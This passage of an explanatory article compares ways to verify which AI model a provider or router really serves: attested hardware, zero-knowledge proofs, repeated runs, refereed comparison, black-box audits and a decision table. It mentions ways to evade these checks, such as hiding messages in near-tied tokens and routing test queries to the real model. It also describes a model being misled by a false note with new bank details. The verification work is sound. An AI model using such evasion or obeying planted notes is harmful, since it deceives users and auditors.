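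Physical access to the machine is the main weakness. According to noze, Nvidia's white paper on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the chip protects against. In 2025, several university teams broke protected areas on Intel and AMD processors by placing inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory. Some teams recovered keys that sign attestations, which an attacker can use to vouch for software that never ran in an enclave.

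How much this matters depends on who holds the machine. A provider with its own data centre has the physical access it needs, so attestation protects users better against a hacker who breaks in over the internet than against the provider itself. A router operator who rents a server usually has no physical access to it. AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its users have to trust Amazon for both the design and the physical security of the hardware.

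### Repeating the run

A checker who has the weights can rerun the model on the finished text. This takes only one pass, so checking a reply is faster than writing it.

Comparing only the text of the replies doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services running Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and had the models always pick the highest-scoring token. The replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in rounding and software. Cankaya's method of recording the chip, software and batch size removes these differences, but the provider has to supply that information.

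Other methods tolerate small differences:

- **TOPLOC** has the provider send a short fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, which the checker compares with values from its own run.
- **DiFR** has the checker repeat the random draws with the same seed and compare the resulting tokens. An honest run should differ only where two tokens were almost tied.
- **SVIP** has the provider return data derived from intermediate values, which the checker tests with a secret task.

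Cankaya found that the number format changed the model's values more than the attention software or the type of chip did. A tolerance wide enough to allow for different chips may therefore still be narrow enough to detect weights that were rounded more coarsely. But any tolerance leaves the provider some freedom, such as hiding a message by choosing between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit the size of such a message but can't rule it out.

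As Song points out, customers of a closed model can't use these methods themselves. They can rely on an auditor who gets access from the provider, but then they have to trust the auditor's result.

### Comparing several servers

In refereed comparison, the method behind a system called Verde, two servers process the same command and commit to their intermediate results. If their replies agree, the user accepts the reply. If they differ, a referee searches for the step where the runs first diverged. It asks both servers for their results halfway through. If these match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee then keeps halving the remaining part. In a run of a million steps, 20 such questions isolate one step, and the referee recomputes only that step instead of the whole run.

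At least one server has to be honest, because two servers that return the same false reply never start a dispute. All servers also have to round exactly the same way, or two honest ones could disagree. The user pays for at least two runs, which still cost far less than a FlashProve proof.

The method suits open models that independent companies run on their own machines. A provider with closed weights would have to share them with another company, because it could make two of its own servers return the same false result.

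### Testing a service from outside

Black-box audits need no cooperation from the provider or the router. The auditor sends ordinary requests and compares the replies with those from a trusted copy of the model or from the official service.

These tests can detect a completely different model fairly easily. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a text classifier identified the source model about 98% of the time across model families, and about 80% of the time between larger and smaller models of one family. When they tried to tell original models from versions with 8-bit weights, they were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They also tried comparing many replies statistically, but when only 20% of the replies came from an 8-bit version, the test flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. Their models date from 2024, but the difficulty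 remains because a copy with well-rounded weights writes almost the same text as the original.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a more sensitive test called IRIS, which asks a service for random digits or coin tosses. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each one favours certain patterns that a classifier can learn.

Suppose a router sends a fraction ε of requests to a substitute model, and a fraction q of the substitute's answers look wrong for the promised model. As with the random checks in a sampled proof, the probability that m requests all fail to reveal the substitution is (1 − εq)ᵐ.

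If the router replaces 30% of replies and half of the substitute's answers look wrong, an auditor who sends 19 requests has a 95% chance of catching the substitution. If it replaces 1%, the auditor needs about 600 requests for the same chance. These figures assume that the promised model never gives wrong-looking answers. In practice it sometimes does, so the auditor needs more requests to avoid false alarms.

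In tests on 17 models, IRIS used 80 requests to look for a router that replaced 30% of replies. It detected the router 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged an honest service 1.7% of the time. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of promised and substitute models, in which the two models were closely related or the promised model had no distinctive pattern. This is a serious gap, because a cheaper model from the same family is an obvious substitute.

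The simulations by Wu and colleagues also show how much the detection rate depends on the pair of models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 10% of the replies attributed to Claude Opus 5, the researchers' knowledge questions exposed the substitution 94% of the time. When GPT-6 Luna wrote half of the replies attributed to GPT-6 Astra, the questions exposed it 78% of the time.

A detected difference doesn't prove fraud. IRIS could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of companies serving the same open model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to different number formats and software. A dishonest router can also evade detection by recognising unusual test questions and sending only those to the real model. Zhang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a project that trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

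An auditor who uses the official service as the reference can't detect when the provider swaps that service's model, because the reference changes too. No black-box audit can show whether a particular payment came from the right model.

### Attested hardware or proofs

People who want to check the provider itself disagree mainly about whether to rely on attested hardware or on proofs.

The main advantages of hardware attestation are speed and availability. An attested model can answer at almost normal speed, handle long agent sessions and use random sampling, while FlashProve takes minutes and is limited to 1,024 tokens. Cai and colleagues consider hardware the most robust defence against swapped software. Hardware can also keep the command secret from the provider's staff, which a zero-knowledge proof can't do. Companies already use attestation. A Google system from November 2025, described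 by noze, gives the company's servers access credentials only after checking their attestations.

Song argues for proofs over attestation because attestation requires trust in the chip maker's signing keys, its internal software and the chip's resistance to attacks that spy on it while it runs. A proof requires no trust in the provider or a hardware vendor, and anyone with the commitment, the request and the reply can check it later. Song also argues that attestation ties users to particular Nvidia chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs. The Google system does include TPUs, but its servers are checked against Google's internal values, so that check alone doesn't let an outsider confirm which model ran.

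A missing equation or a faulty verifier can let a false proof pass, but outsiders can inspect the mathematics and software that proofs rely on. Attested hardware requires users to trust a device whose design is partly secret and which the provider may keep in its own building. Proofs are therefore better when users distrust the provider, even though current systems handle only short texts. If users are instead worried about a router operator who rents a server, attested hardware is good enough for most purposes and available sooner.

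New evidence could change this assessment. Supporters of hardware would have reason to switch to proofs if a provider could prove a 50,000-token agent session within seconds at a few times the normal cost, or if criminals used a stolen attestation key in a real fraud. Supporters of proofs would have reason to reconsider if independent teams spent years attacking a new generation of chips in their own laboratories without recovering a key, or if a widely used verifier accepted a forged proof.

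Users can also combine attested hardware with zero-knowledge proofs. An app could act immediately on a reply from attested hardware and have the provider prove the reply later. A thief would then have to break the hardware to steal anything, and the missing proof would still expose the theft.

### A decision table

You can narrow the choice by answering five questions. The answer to the first may include the company that hosts the agent, since Grigor and colleagues cite cases of developers impersonating their own agents for financial gain.

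| Question | Answer | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the user distrust? | The router | Direct connection, signed replies or an attested router |
| | The agent's host | Notarised or attested connections to the model and tools |
| | The provider | Proofs, an attested model or a repeated run |
| | The model's judgement | Explicit limits on the action |
| Are the weights open? | Yes | Repeated runs, fingerprints or refereed comparison |
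| | No | Proofs, attested hardware or an auditor with access |
| Can the user reverse the action? | Yes | Act first and check some replies later |
| | No | Finish the check before acting |
| How long can the user wait? | Less than a second | Signatures, limits or attested hardware |
| | Minutes or longer | Proofs or repeated runs |
| Must a third party be convinced? | No | Any check the user trusts |
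| | Yes | Signatures for what the provider sent, proofs for which model ran |

**A chat question.** Suppose someone uses a router to ask a closed model to explain a tax rule. They want the answer within seconds, can check it elsewhere before relying on it, and don't have to convince anyone else. A direct connection or a signed reply is enough, since generating a proof would take longer than checking the answer on the tax authority's website. If they use the router every day, an occasional black-box audit can show whether the router regularly substitutes another model.

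A **regulator** wants to know whether a provider serves the closed model that an evaluator tested. It distrusts the provider, can wait for weeks and may have to defend its findings in court. It should disguise its test requests and require commitments in advance, as in *IMMACULATE*. If the law gives the regulator access to the weights, its staff can repeat those runs. This is the most practical method today because it works with long texts and large models. Without access, the regulator needs proofs, and sampled proofs would be enough to reveal a different model. Black-box audits can help it decide which providers to examine first, but providers can evade them too easily for the results to settle a case.

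**The invoice.** The user wants to pay Acme 250 euros for invoice 4417 through a router and a closed model. The transfer is hard to reverse, but there is time even for a proof. The user could ask for a full proof of the payment call, or combine a signed reply with a payment limit. The limit allows exactly 250 euros to Acme's stored account, once, and only with authentic evidence of delivery. In both cases, the money stays in the account until the check has passed:

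| What goes wrong | Signature and payment limit | Full proof alone |
|---|---|---|
| The router changes the account number | No money lost | No money lost |
| An employee of the provider changes 250 to 2,500 | No money lost | No money lost |
| A false note gives new bank details and the model believes it | No money lost | The thief is paid |
| The model confuses Acme with another company | No money lost | The wrong company is paid |
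| The model ignores the delivery condition | No money lost | Acme is paid too early |
| The provider uses a cheaper model, which proposes the right payment | No money lost, swap unnoticed | No payment, swap exposed |

The signature and the limit leave less money at risk than a full proof alone. If the limit is correct and the agent can't bypass it, the worst outcome is that the user pays Acme 250 euros too early because of false delivery evidence. With only a full proof, the possible loss depends on what the bank allows. If the account holds 20,000 euros, a false note could cause the model to send all of it to a thief, and the proof would still be valid.

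The limit would prevent these losses even without the signature. The signature lets the user detect that a router has tampered with the payment call, so they can stop using that router. A full proof is worth adding when the AI must make a judgement that a limit can't check, such as which of ten suppliers' offers is best. The proof then shows that the promised model made the choice, while the limit still caps the loss.
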